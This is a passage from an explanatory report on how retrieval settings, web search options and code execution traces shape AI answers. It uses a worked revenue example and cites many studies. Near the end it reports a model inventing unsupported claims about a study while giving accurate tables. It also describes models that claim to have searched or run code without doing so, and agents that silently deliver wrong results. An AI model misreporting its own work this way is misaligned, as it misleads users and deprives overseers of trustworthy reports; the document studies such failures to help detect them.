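| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

The new questions don't seem harder for people, since human searchers solved 31% of them, compared with 30% of the BrowseComp questions. So the models probably scored lower because memory no longer helped them, although a search engine might also cover recent, obscure events less well. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 models tested but beat GLM 5.1 on the new questions, which suggests memory had helped some models more than others.

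*EvoBrowseComp* (2026) found a similar pattern with 800 English and Chinese questions about recent events. Even leading models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them.

A high score on an older search test is weak evidence that the model found its answers through search, because it may have been able to answer from memory. But a model that can answer from memory may still rely on a page it has retrieved. To find out whether the retrieved evidence produced a particular answer, someone would have to change or remove that evidence and run the question again.

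### Whether dependence matters if the source supports the claim

One could object that none of this matters to someone who checks the source. If page 41 of the annual report shows that Tarn Valley's revenue grew by 15%, the reader has good evidence for 15%, however the model came up with it. A historian may remember a date and then look up a reference for it, and few people would call the footnote dishonest.

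The objection holds for readers who open a current, suitable page and find the claim there. But most readers don't open the page. For them, a citation is useful mainly as a sign that the system consulted a source before answering, so a citation added afterward is misleading.

The objection is weakest when the model's memory is out of date. Two models might be asked about 100 facts, 10 of which have changed since training. The first answers from memory and then looks for pages that agree. The second takes each answer from the latest reliable page. Both give the same answers on the 90 unchanged facts, with equally good citations. The first model gets the other 10 wrong, but if it finds old pages that support its answers, all 100 of its citations will pass a check for support. Luna's PayPal answer may be an example, since an article from Chriss's time as chief executive could support the claim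 when read by itself.

Checking whether the cited page supports the answer catches most of these errors. When Walters and colleagues asked direct questions and requested sources, 33 of the 727 citations they graded for the answer itself were attached to outdated answers. In 27 of the 33, the cited page contradicted the answer, so a reader who opened it could have found the mistake. The page might have reassured the reader in at most 6 of the 727 cases. That share could be higher when the question contains the outdated claim, as the PayPal question did.

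Dependence is no guarantee of accuracy either. Jeripity Venkata's models depended heavily on the document they received, and so they repeated false answers.

Knowing whether an answer depends on the retrieved evidence does help predict what the system will do when that evidence changes. Suppose Tarn Valley finds an accounting error and corrects its 2025 revenue to $224 million, which lowers its growth from 15% to 12%. A system that takes the figure from the company's report will start to answer 12%. A system that answers from memory and adds the citation afterward will still answer 15%, and it may cite the corrected report.

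## How retrieval settings decide what the model can see

Settings that most users never see determine which few passages of a long document reach the model. The passage with the answer can drop out at almost any step, usually without an error message, and the model then can't use it.

Suppose Tarn Valley's annual report is 100,000 tokens long and a developer uploads it to OpenAI's file search tool. To answer the question about growth, the model needs the line "Total revenue 200 230".

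### Extracting and splitting the text

The software first converts the file to plain text and can lose content in the process. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about US company filings that at first extracted only 40 characters of NVIDIA's section on risk factors. Every section heading appears in both the table of contents and the body of a filing, and the program had apparently used the wrong one. The corrected version extracted 114,916 characters. Before the correction, a search for NVIDIA's risks would have run normally but found almost nothing.

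Extraction can also change numbers. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, converted a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. In one table, the converter put the digits of an interest rate in one cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so 11.00 became 1100. Only 11 rows of figures (0.09%) had an error of this size, but a model that copies such a row will give a wrong answer that matches the retrieved text, and readers can find the mistake only by checking the original PDF.

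Developers can check this step with a request that returns a file's text content, which OpenAI lists in *Vector Stores*, the reference page for its file collections. The page also lists a status for each file, such as "in_progress" or "completed", because a search may miss a file that is still being processed.

Next, the software splits the text into passages, often called chunks. By default, OpenAI makes each passage 800 tokens long and repeats the last 400 tokens of one passage at the start of the next. Any stretch of up to 400 tokens therefore appears whole in at least one passage, so the line for total revenue will stay intact. But to interpret that line, the model also needs the header, which shows the years the two columns cover and whether the figures are in millions. The header may be too far up the table to fall in the same passage.

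In the Gujarat report, the nearest statement of units was typically 13 lines above a figure and sometimes as many as 143. The report uses both lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so mistaking one for the other changes a figure by a factor of 100. When Tamang and colleagues simply split the text every 2,000 characters, 18% of the passages with table figures had no unit and 46% had no year. A program that copied the relevant headers into each passage nearly eliminated the missing units, but 29% of the passages still had no year.

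Singh (2026), in *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reports a more reassuring result. Singh tested three ways of extracting text and three ways of splitting it, using 800 questions about four Indian government documents. Every combination preserved more than 98% of the evidence in at least one passage. But Singh looked for short quotations and did not check whether the passage also contained the header needed to interpret them. Singh had also discarded questions whose evidence didn't match the source text, which may have removed some cases of damaged extraction.

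Developers sometimes leave text out on purpose. *FinVeriQA* excludes tables from its passages because it gets figures from structured company data instead. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that discards passages of 20 tokens or fewer. This filter could remove a revenue line that ends up alone in the last passage of a file. The study recorded whether each answer was still in the text after splitting and filtering. Any developer with a set of test questions can run the same check.

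### Finding the right passages

An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector. When a query arrives, the same model converts it too, and the software compares the two, often by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(q, p) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{p}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}$ is the query's vector and $\mathbf{p}$ is the passage's. The score is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions, which usually means the texts are about similar things. OpenAI's example is the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" shares no keywords with it but scores 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares more keywords but scores only 28%.

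Matching passages by subject is less useful in a financial report, where hundreds of rows have much the same subject. Tarn Valley's report may give revenue in the main accounts, a five-year summary and a breakdown by division. Those passages will have similar vectors, and the one with the right figure may not rank first.

OpenAI's file search can also rewrite the query automatically, for example by shortening a request for the height of the main office building to "primary office building height". If a rewrite of the Tarn Valley question dropped "last year", passages about growth in 2023 would match just as well as passages about 2025.

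Rewriting a query before searching can improve or worsen retrieval. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026) tested several methods on 150 questions about US company filings, retrieving five passages each time. Basic vector search found 34% of the pages that contained the answers. Spelling out abbreviations and standardizing dates lowered this to 27%. Having a model write an imaginary answer passage, then searching for similar text, raised it to 40%, even though the imaginary passage could contain invented figures.

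Filters can remove the right file before ranking begins. OpenAI lets developers restrict a search by attributes such as date or region. A filter on file names works only if the developer has added the name as an attribute, because the filter does not use the uploaded file's name. A developer who overlooked this could exclude an annual report while trying to select it.

Many systems combine vector search with keyword search. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only a passage's position in each list:

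$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}(p)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{vector}}(p)}$$

This is the version Kobeissi and Langlais used, with equal weight for both lists. Suppose the passage containing total revenue ranks first on the keyword list but 50th on the vector list. Its score is 1/61 + 1/110, or about 0.0255. A passage that ranks tenth on both lists scores 2/70, or about 0.0286, so it ranks higher. If enough passages outrank the best keyword match this way, it could miss the final selection. OpenAI also uses reciprocal rank fusion and lets developers change the weights.

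Some systems then use a reranker, a second model that reorders the candidates after comparing each one more closely with the query. Kobeissi and Langlais used one to choose the best 5 of 20 passages, which raised the share of answer pages found from 34% to 41%. A passage that ranked 21st in the initial search would still be missed, because the reranker received only the top 20.

Finally, the software removes passages that score below a threshold and keeps a limited number of the rest. OpenAI warns that a higher threshold may exclude useful passages. The model does not receive a passage that misses either cutoff, even narrowly.

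### How much of a report reaches the model

OpenAI's current documentation lists the same defaults of 800 tokens per passage and 400 tokens of overlap. The limit of 20 passages is less certain because it comes from OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, a guide to an older interface that the company scheduled to shut down in August 2026. The current API lets developers request 1 to 50 passages, but its reference lists no default for the file search tool. When a developer searches a file collection directly, without a model, the default maximum is 10 passages.

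With 800-token passages and a new one every 400 tokens, the number of passages in a 100,000-token report is

$$1 + \frac{100{,}000 - 800}{400} = 249.$$

Twenty passages are about 8% of the total. If all 20 are consecutive, they contain 800 + 19 × 400 = 8,400 tokens of distinct text, because each one repeats half of the one before. If none overlap, they contain 16,000. The other common limits work out as follows:

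| Passages returned | Share of the 249 passages | Distinct text, in tokens | Share of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 4,400 to 8,000 | 4% to 8% |
| 20 | 8% | 8,400 to 16,000 | 8% to 16% |
| 50 | 20% | 20,400 to 40,000 | 20% to 40% |

These figures are for a single search. A model that searches again with a different query may receive other parts of the report.

Longer passages wouldn't necessarily help, because fewer would fit. The older guide also gives a budget of 16,000 tokens for search results, which is enough for 20 passages of 800 tokens but only three of the maximum length, 4,096 tokens.

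### When "the file does not say" is wrong

Suppose the search returns 20 passages from the chairman's letter, the market outlook and a discussion of pump sales. All of them mention revenue or growth, but none includes the table with the company's totals. The model replies, "The report does not show how much total revenue grew." This is wrong, because the table is in the report but not in the passages the model received. A user who knows only that the model had the file will probably assume the reply covers all 100,000 tokens.

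Tamang and colleagues found a real case in the Gujarat report when they asked for the difference between the state's fiscal deficit and its revenue surplus, which appear 47 lines apart in the same statement. Their vector search returned sets of eight passages, none of which contained both figures, and the model replied that it couldn't find the deficit. In the full test of 51 questions, the same system declined to answer 11 that could be answered from the report.

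Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, produced the same effect by changing only the amount of text the model received. They asked a small Mistral model questions that Wikipedia could answer and told it to write "NONE" if the passages weren't sufficient. It wrote "NONE" for about 30% of questions when given 500 tokens of passages and about 11% when given 10,000. Many of the "NONE" answers therefore reflected the limit on text rather than a gap in Wikipedia.

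When a model reports that a file lacks something, a developer should read the returned passages, if the tool provides them, or search the file for a term such as "Total revenue". An application can also tell the model to write "the passages I retrieved do not say", which is more accurate because the model may not have seen the whole file.

A system can also answer a question when the file doesn't contain the answer. Tamang and colleagues included five questions whose answers were not in the Gujarat report, and the vector search system answered four of them.

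### What happens when the settings change

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the model receives the right one, and that it receives both a figure and its header. When Tamang and colleagues doubled the number of passages from 8 to 16, the accuracy of their vector search system rose from 15.7% to 35.3%, and the cost per question rose by 41%.

But extra text can distract the model. In Bennani and Moslonka's experiment, answer quality held steady up to about 2,500 tokens of passages and was 4% to 5% lower at 10,000. They used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may cope better with long contexts. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark based on US company filings, has a separate category for failures in which the model receives the right passage but misleading ones distract it.

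The drawbacks of overlap between passages may outweigh its benefits. Bennani and Moslonka found no measurable benefit from an overlap of up to 20%. OpenAI's default is 50%, which roughly doubles the number of passages. Without overlap, the Tarn Valley report would have 125 passages, and any 20 of them would contain 16,000 tokens of distinct text. But the experiment used Wikipedia, and overlap may be more useful in a financial report if it keeps a table's header with its figures.

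Whether keyword or vector search works better depends on the documents. Singh found that BM25, the standard keyword method, did better on two of the four government documents, while vector search did better on the other two. Results also depend on the embedding model. On one type of table question, the widely used MPNet-base retrieved 43% of the evidence, while the other methods retrieved 79% to 97%. It was only moderately worse on other questions, so a developer who tested it on ordinary prose might not notice the problem.

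Two studies of financial documents got opposite results when comparing vector search with BM25. Kobeissi and Langlais found 34% of answer pages with vectors and only 7% with BM25. Tamang and colleagues got 51.0% of answers right with BM25 and 35.3% with the better of their vector methods. The most likely reason is that Kobeissi and Langlais searched filings from many companies, and BM25 found the right filing for only 32% of questions. Tamang and colleagues searched a single report, so BM25 didn't have to find the right document first.

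A search can find the right filing but miss the pages that contain the answer. Kobeissi and Langlais's basic vector search found the right filing 88% of the time but missed most of the answer pages. Even when they restricted the search to the right filing, retrieving five passages covered just 60% of those pages. A citation that names only the file would look correct in many of these failures.

Search results can also get worse as a collection grows, even if nobody changes a setting. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of preparing documents for search. With simple fixed-length passages and one of the embedding models, the share of relevant documents among the first 100 results fell from 83% to 57% as one collection grew from 10,000 documents to a million. In another collection, the same growth lowered it only from 99% to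 95%. If Tarn Valley keeps adding files to a collection, a passage the search used to find may fall below the cutoff.

Caspari and colleagues found that no method was best in every case, and that methods requiring more computation rarely beat simple splitting. Adding the document's title to every passage took little computation and performed well in most of their tests. For Tarn Valley, a title such as "Annual Report 2025" could supply some of the missing context, but not the column labels.

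### Agents that read files themselves

A developer can give the model tools to list files, search for exact words and open the parts it selects, instead of sending it a fixed set of passages. A model used this way is often called an agent. It could search Tarn Valley's report for "Total revenue" and then read upward from that line to the header.

Tamang and colleagues built a system like this that got 58.8% of the Gujarat questions right. The same agent got only 27.5% with a vector search tool, so the ability to search repeatedly doesn't explain the better result. Exact word matching probably does, since BM25 scored 51.0% without an agent, and the gap between that and 58.8% could easily be chance. The agent also cost almost three times as much per question as BM25.

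The evidence comes from one document and 51 questions. All three authors are affiliated with the company TwoSpoon and designed both the system and the test. They acknowledge adding questions partway through in areas where they knew passage-based search was weak.

Other comparisons point in a similar direction, some only weakly. In *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), agents did better on 116 questions about past chats with grep, a command that finds exact text, than with vector search, although the study doesn't claim that this holds for other material. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 82.2% of questions about document collections using BM25, while the same model scored 78.6% with Google's ready-made file search. The reported margins of error are about two points each, so the two may be equally good.

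Agents' tools also have cutoffs. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), one agent's search tool returns at most 30 file paths, and its reading tool returns only the first 8,000 characters of a document. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 2,000 tokens, or the first 2% of Tarn Valley's report, probably the cover, the contents page and part of the chairman's letter. The trace would show that the agent had opened the annual report, even though it could not have reached the accounts with that tool.

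### Adding irrelevant documents

An agent must also decide which files to open, which becomes harder when most of them are irrelevant. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested this with an invented "data room", a folder of documents like those investors examine before a deal. It contained company filings, credit memos, committee minutes and investment rules. For one question, the agent had to determine whether a fund could buy a certain type of bond on a certain date, which required finding the version of the rules in force on that date and the relevant clause.

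Six models answered 41 questions three times each, using tools to search and read the files. In one condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the other, it held the whole collection:

| Model | Correct, needed documents only | Correct, full folder | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | 5.8 → 18.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | 7.0 → 16.1 |
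| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | 9.2 → 25.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | 11.7 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | 9.8 → 22.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | 12.6 → 19.9 |

Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points, although the questions and the evidence needed to answer them were the same. The models also did more work, and each correct answer cost 1.6 to 7 times as much.

The direction of the change is more convincing than its size. The study's only author, Sánchez, works for a company called Toryx, and the study used only 41 questions, two of which turned out to be defective. Without those two, only Qwen and Gemini showed a fall clearly larger than chance would explain.

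The automatic grader also made mistakes. It could reject "$8.4M" when the expected answer was "$8.4 million", and it marked answers to one question wrong unless they included an unrequested detail. Accepting equivalent wordings changed 46 results from wrong to right. Sánchez reviewed a sample of the grades without knowing which model had produced each answer. He does not rank the models because most differences between them could be due to chance.

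The experiment doesn't show why the models did worse. They may have missed a document, misread it or run out of time to search. Fable 5 reached its search limit in 55% of its runs with the full folder, and had to answer with what it had found, but it never reached the limit with the smaller folder. A higher limit might have recovered some of its lost accuracy.

### Web search settings

Web search has similar limits, but it searches the internet. OpenAI lets developers set how much text from search results the model receives to low, medium (the default) or high. These labels don't stand for exact numbers of tokens or sources. A separate setting removes the usual cap on the total text returned during a long search, but the web search context can't exceed 128,000 tokens, even for a model that accepts more.

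Developers can also list up to 100 sites to permit or up to 100 to block. These lists can keep out unreliable material, but they can also exclude the best source. If a developer permits only major news sites, the model can't open the annual report on Tarn Valley's own site, and the October story about a single quarter may be the best result left. Readers couldn't tell from the answer that the model had been unable to open the report.

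An application can give the search tool an approximate location, including a city, region, country and time zone. Someone in California who asks for the minimum wage may therefore get a different answer from someone in Texas, even if they type the same words. Someone who later reads only the question and answer may not know which location the search used.

The choice between live and stored pages determines how recent the evidence can be. If the tool is limited to stored pages and its copy of Tarn Valley's site dates from February 2026, it won't find the report published in March. An older preview version of OpenAI's tool ignores this setting and always uses live access, so a developer who turned live access off could wrongly believe the model had used only stored pages.

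### What to record to repeat an answer

The search calculation itself is fairly easy to reproduce. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports that repeated vector searches with FAISS, a widely used search library, returned identical results when the setup was controlled. Changes to the embedding model, the documents or the surrounding software are a greater threat to reproducibility.

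Search results can change without any action by the developer. OpenAI's "auto" setting uses its latest reranker, so the same query could return different passages after an update. Developers can choose a dated version instead. After a developer removes a file, its passages may still appear in searches for a short time, so a list of the files in a collection may not match what the search used. OpenAI also records how it split each file, but for some older files it lists the method only as "other".

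To repeat an answer, a developer would need to save the following:

| Part of the process | What to record |
|---|---|
| Files | The exact version of every file in the collection, and the extracted text |
| Passages | The splitting method, passage length and overlap |
| Embedding | The model, its version and the length of its vectors |
| Query | The user's question, the query after any rewriting, and any filters |
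| Ranking | The weights for keywords and vectors, and the version of the reranker |
| Cutoffs | The score threshold, the maximum number of passages and any token budget |
| Web search | The date and time, amount of context, permitted and blocked sites, location, and whether pages were live or stored |
| Agent tools | Every call and result, and the limits on searching and reading |
| Answer | The model version, instructions and sampling settings |

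Saving the passages that reached the model lets an auditor give a model the same evidence again without repeating the search. But if the original answer was "the report does not say", the auditor also needs the searched files and the retrieval settings to find out what the search did not retrieve.

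## What a code execution trace shows

If a model computes Tarn Valley's growth with a short program, anyone with the same program, spreadsheet and software versions can usually rerun it without the model and get the same number. Answers written from retrieved passages are less predictable, because the model may write a different answer even if a developer saves the passages and gives them to it again.

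A saved program and its output let the reader repeat the calculation and compare the result with the answer, whereas a citation gives the reader a page to check.

Repeating a calculation also repeats any mistakes in it. Sánchez could regenerate every table in the data-room study exactly, but the tables still contained the automatic grader's mistakes.

### What a complete trace contains

| Part of the trace | What to keep | How it can go missing |
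|---|---|---|
| Input files | The exact files the program read | Someone updates the spreadsheet and overwrites the old version |
| Code | Every program the model ran, in order | The developer saves only the last one |
| Versions | The programming language and all add-on packages, with version numbers | The provider installed the packages in advance, so the code doesn't list them |
| Random seed | The number that determines a program's random choices | The program never set one |
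| Logs | Printed output, warnings and row counts | The program printed only the final figure |
| Errors | Messages from failed runs | A later attempt worked, and nobody kept the earlier ones |
| Output files | Charts, tables and cleaned data | The container expired |

The seed matters only if the program makes random choices, such as drawing 500 invoices from a long list. With the same seed and software, it will draw the same 500 each time.

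Software versions are easy to overlook. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) asked three coding agents to write programs for 50 tasks in four languages, and to list every package needed with its exact version. They then ran each program on a machine with only the language and its basic tools installed. In Python, 88% of Codex's programs worked the first time, compared with 86% of Claude Code's and 32% of Gemini Code Assist's. Only 18% of Claude Code's Java programs did.

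Nearly all the complete software projects ran after up to ten rounds of repairs. A six-line calculation should be easier to get running, but even a short program can depend on a lot of other software. Installing pandas, a popular Python package for working with tables, also installs five other packages.

### The revenue example in code

Suppose Tarn Valley's spreadsheet is a file called `sales.csv`, with one row for each month of 2024 and 2025. Its columns are `year`, `month`, `sales`, `service` and `total`, with amounts in millions of dollars. The `sales` column covers only pumps. A correct program could look like this:

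```python
import pandas as pd

data = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
yearly = data.groupby("year")["total"].sum()
growth = yearly[2025] / yearly[2024] - 1
print(f"{yearly[2024]:.0f} {yearly[2025]:.0f} {growth:.1%}")
```

It reads the file, adds up the `total` column for each year, computes the growth rate and prints `200 230 15.0%`.

Now suppose the model picks the column whose name sounds most like revenue:

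```python
yearly = data.groupby("year")["sales"].sum()
```

The program runs just as smoothly and prints `120 150 25.0%`, which is the growth of the pump business.

A program can also lose data. Suppose an accountant marked December 2025 as provisional by typing `23*` instead of `23`. Pandas then treats the `total` column as text, and the original program stops with an error because it can't divide text. OpenAI notes that a model whose code fails can keep rewriting and running it until it succeeds. Here the model might add this line after reading the file:

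```python
data["total"] = pd.to_numeric(data["total"], errors="coerce")
```

The new line converts the column to numbers and replaces anything it can't convert with a missing value, which the sum ignores. The program now drops December's $23 million without a warning and prints `200 207 3.5%`.

The best clue is the error message from the failed attempt, which is one reason to keep it. Printing a row count with `data["total"].count()` would also have helped, because the result would have been 23 instead of 24.

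### Three claims about a program

When a model reports a computed figure, three claims are easy to confuse: that the code ran, that it computes the stated quantity, and that this quantity answers the question.

A trace shows whether the code ran, provided that the software that executed it recorded the trace. A statement in the model's answer that it ran code is much weaker evidence, because such statements sometimes describe runs that never happened.

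The trace helps with the second claim but may not settle it. Anyone can see that the second program used the `sales` column, but they also have to know that the column covers only pumps. The third program's code looks reasonable until the reader opens the spreadsheet and finds the asterisk.

The third claim takes judgment. Suppose Tarn Valley bought a competitor in July 2025. Its reported revenue still grew 15%, but an investor who wants to know whether the original business is growing may need a figure that excludes the acquisition. The trace can't show which figure the investor meant.

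Code that runs without errors often computes the wrong thing. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write database queries for 100 questions, using three prompts. Between 82% and 84% of the queries ran, but only 20% to 24% returned the right answer. Haiku is a small model and the setup was deliberately simple, so better systems should score much higher.

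Dutta and Moharir also compared the operations in each query with those in a reference query. Of the 66 correct answers across the three prompts, 35 failed this check. Some of these queries may have produced the right answer by luck, such as one that didn't exclude trial accounts from a database that had none. Others may have been valid queries that the checker couldn't match to the reference. For example, if the Tarn Valley program averaged the monthly figures instead of adding them, it would still get 15%, because both years have twelve months. The result would be wrong only if a month were missing.

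Errors that trigger no warning are also common in longer analyses. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent called DS-STAR scored zero. In 405 of them, or 38% of all 1,054 tasks it attempted, the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a problem. In one case, a system that had to put two top-five rankings side by side instead paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

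Software can catch some of these mistakes while the analysis runs. Yan and colleagues built a system that records each operation and checks it against the data. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects a search for "United States". It lists every value in the column before rejecting the search, because a preview of the first few rows might miss one.

The new system made 289 silent errors on the same tasks, compared with DS-STAR's 405. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but errors in choosing data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This is consistent with the fact that a program can check whether two tables match more easily than whether they are the right tables.

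Comparing the output with a known correct result can catch errors that are not apparent from the code or the log. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) compared AI-written data-cleaning scripts with a reference output. Most were more than 99% accurate, but a Python script by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was only 87.96% accurate even though it ran without error.

### Asking for a new analysis

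Running a saved program again is different from asking the model to redo the analysis, because the model then writes a new program and may make different choices.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models the same twelve files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to work out how often departments reappointed people, then test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature ten times.

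Results varied even at temperature zero. Some programs left out files or handled missing department names differently, and the sort order could change which record counted as a person's first appointment. Most runs matched a human analyst's finding of no statistically significant relationship, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion. The instructions left these choices open, as a manager's instructions often do, so a result that differed from the analyst's was not necessarily wrong.

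In a much larger experiment, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets. For each dataset, the AI analysts all tested the same hypothesis and estimated the same quantity, but they often reached conflicting conclusions. Another model read the full traces and rejected a third of the analyses as invalid, but conclusions still conflicted among the rest.

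Some of the variation was deliberate, because Bertran and colleagues told some analysts to be skeptical and others to look for supporting results. The share of analyses that backed the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most skeptical instructions and those that most encouraged a search for support. A single reproducible program could therefore be one of many that someone tried, and its trace wouldn't show the others.

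Reviewers may miss the problem in a finished report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different assigned beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Even so, 86% of their reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

Other tests found more agreement. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) repeated an analysis three times on identical data. All three yes-or-no conclusions matched in 70% to 85% of cases for the three stronger models, compared with 15% to 45% for the older Qwen3-32B. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) found no contradictions in the central conclusions of 39 AI reports that re-examined published research. That is a looser test, since two analyses can produce quite different numbers without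 contradicting each other.

### Computed and uncomputed answers

Code helps most when a problem has many steps. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to solve math problems in words or by writing Python programs. As the problems became more complex, accuracy fell from 69% to 11% in words but stayed at 86% or higher with Python. All 500 Python programs ran, so any wrong answers they gave came without an error message.

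Stronger models gain less from using code. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that code improved accuracy only modestly across 436 problems, but made answers to long problems more reliable. A program of fewer than 40 lines correctly solved the longest problem, which had 11 parts.

Code also helps when a model has to pick out or add up items in a large body of data. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested 15 models on data returned by other software, and they often did better on such questions by writing code than by answering directly. Describing to the models how the data was organized almost always improved the results further.

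A tested calculator can be safer than a program the model writes from scratch. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Goodell and colleagues on clinical calculations, such as risk scores. Giving models a calculator built for each task cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for a Llama-based system and from 64% to 4.8% for a GPT-based one. Models also did better with these calculators than when they wrote and ran their own code. With a calculator, the model doesn't have to supply the formula, but it still has to choose the right calculator and enter the right values.

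### Values that only a tool can supply

The contrast is greatest when a model can't know the answer. PEN-STACK is a set of software tools for planning how to insert genes into the human genome. In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) gave three models 40 planning goals, each requiring six values, such as a safety score for a location in the genome and the expected number of unintended insertions.

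| Model | Invented, no tools | Invented, no tools but told not to invent | Invented, with tools | Resolved by a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Nemotron, 120 billion parameters | 100% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 97.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 27% |

When the models had the tools, Ali and colleagues compared every value in the models' answers with the output of a direct call to the same tool and found no mismatches on any of the 40 goals.

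The near-total invention without tools is not a general hallucination rate. Ali and colleagues chose six values that a model could get only by running the tools, and the ordinary prompt told the models to fill in all six, so any number given without the tools was bound to count as invented. They also wrote the goals, prompts and scoring rule for this test of their own product, and they included no leading model.

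Telling the models not to invent values removed nearly all the inventions, even without tools. Ali and colleagues stress that this is no guarantee, because the smallest model still invented 5 of its 240 values. Even a result of zero inventions in 240 values is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. With the instruction alone, a model could only decline to give a value, whereas the tools could supply one.

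In the version tested, the tools could return numbers for only four of the six values. The percentages in the last column also count cases where a tool reported that a value was unknown. The two larger models obtained numbers for 54% and 59% of the values, and the smallest model for 20%.

A value that matches the tool's output can still be wrong, because the tool may be inaccurate. Ali and colleagues write that their system guarantees "provenance and not validity". One of their tools predicts how active an inserted gene will be at a given location. The correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements was 0.57 when it used the data it was trained on, but only about 0.16 when it used its default data. The tool marks predictions from the default data as unvalidated.

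The same tool estimates a gene's activity at a single point in time, but its output has the label `p_durable`, which sounds like the chance that the gene will stay active. Ali and colleagues kept the old label so that existing software would still work. A model could run the tool, copy the number exactly and still mislead someone who wanted to know how long a treatment would last.

### Accurate tables with an invented explanation

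A model can also report computed numbers accurately but invent the explanation that goes with them. Sánchez describes an incident from September 3, 2026, during work on the data-room paper with Claude Fable 5, one of the models in the study. Fable 5 produced accurate tables from the result files, but in the same session it made three kinds of unsupported statements about the study.

The AI wrongly claimed that a script called `rebuild_paper1a_strong.py` generated the study's difficult multi-step questions and that the paper had no test of such questions. It also ranked the criticisms a hostile reviewer might make, based on an account of the study's design that it had not checked.

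The false statements sounded as confident as the accurate ones. Sánchez noticed that the model's account of the study was inconsistent, challenged it and checked the source documents. Fable 5 then wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The documents are better evidence than this admission, because a model can be wrong about its own mistakes.

This is a single case, and Sánchez does not use it to estimate how often models do this. The supporting transcript is not public, though reviewers can request it.

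The risk is greatest when an analysis ends in a written report, because readers may assume that the traces behind the numbers also support the prose. *DSAEval* (2026), a test of data-science agents, raises a similar concern about reports that execution traces don't back up. If a model reports that Tarn Valley's revenue grew by 15% and that the program removed duplicate months first, the output `200 230 15.0%` supports only the growth figure. Someone has to read the code to check the claim about duplicates, and in this case the code contains no check for duplicates.

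## Answers that report tool results they did not get

Claude Fable 5 invented an explanation for the data-room study's tables, but the tables were real. Models sometimes invent tool results too, by reporting a search that never ran or a total that no program computed.

When a model is asked to look up Tarn Valley's revenue growth and gives a wrong answer, it may never have used a tool. It may write, "I checked the annual report, and revenue grew by 12%," without opening the report. This is easy to detect, because the trace recorded by the software that runs the tools will contain no tool call.

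The model may also have used a tool that failed. For example, it might ask a sales database for 24 months of revenue and get only the first 21. It then compares the $170 million from nine months of 2025 with the total for all of 2024 and reports that revenue fell by 15%. If the database returned an error message, anyone reading the trace would see it. If it returned the 21 rows as though they were complete, the trace would look normal to a reader who didn't count them.

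A tool can also work correctly on the wrong input. For example, a model might query a financial-data service for growth in 2024 when the user asked about 2025, then accurately report the 8% that comes back. The user gets a wrong answer, but the model has not fabricated anything, unlike one that reports a result when no tool ran or the tool returned nothing usable. The trace contains the year but doesn't mark it as a mistake, so a reader has to compare it with the question to find the error.

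### Results without a tool call

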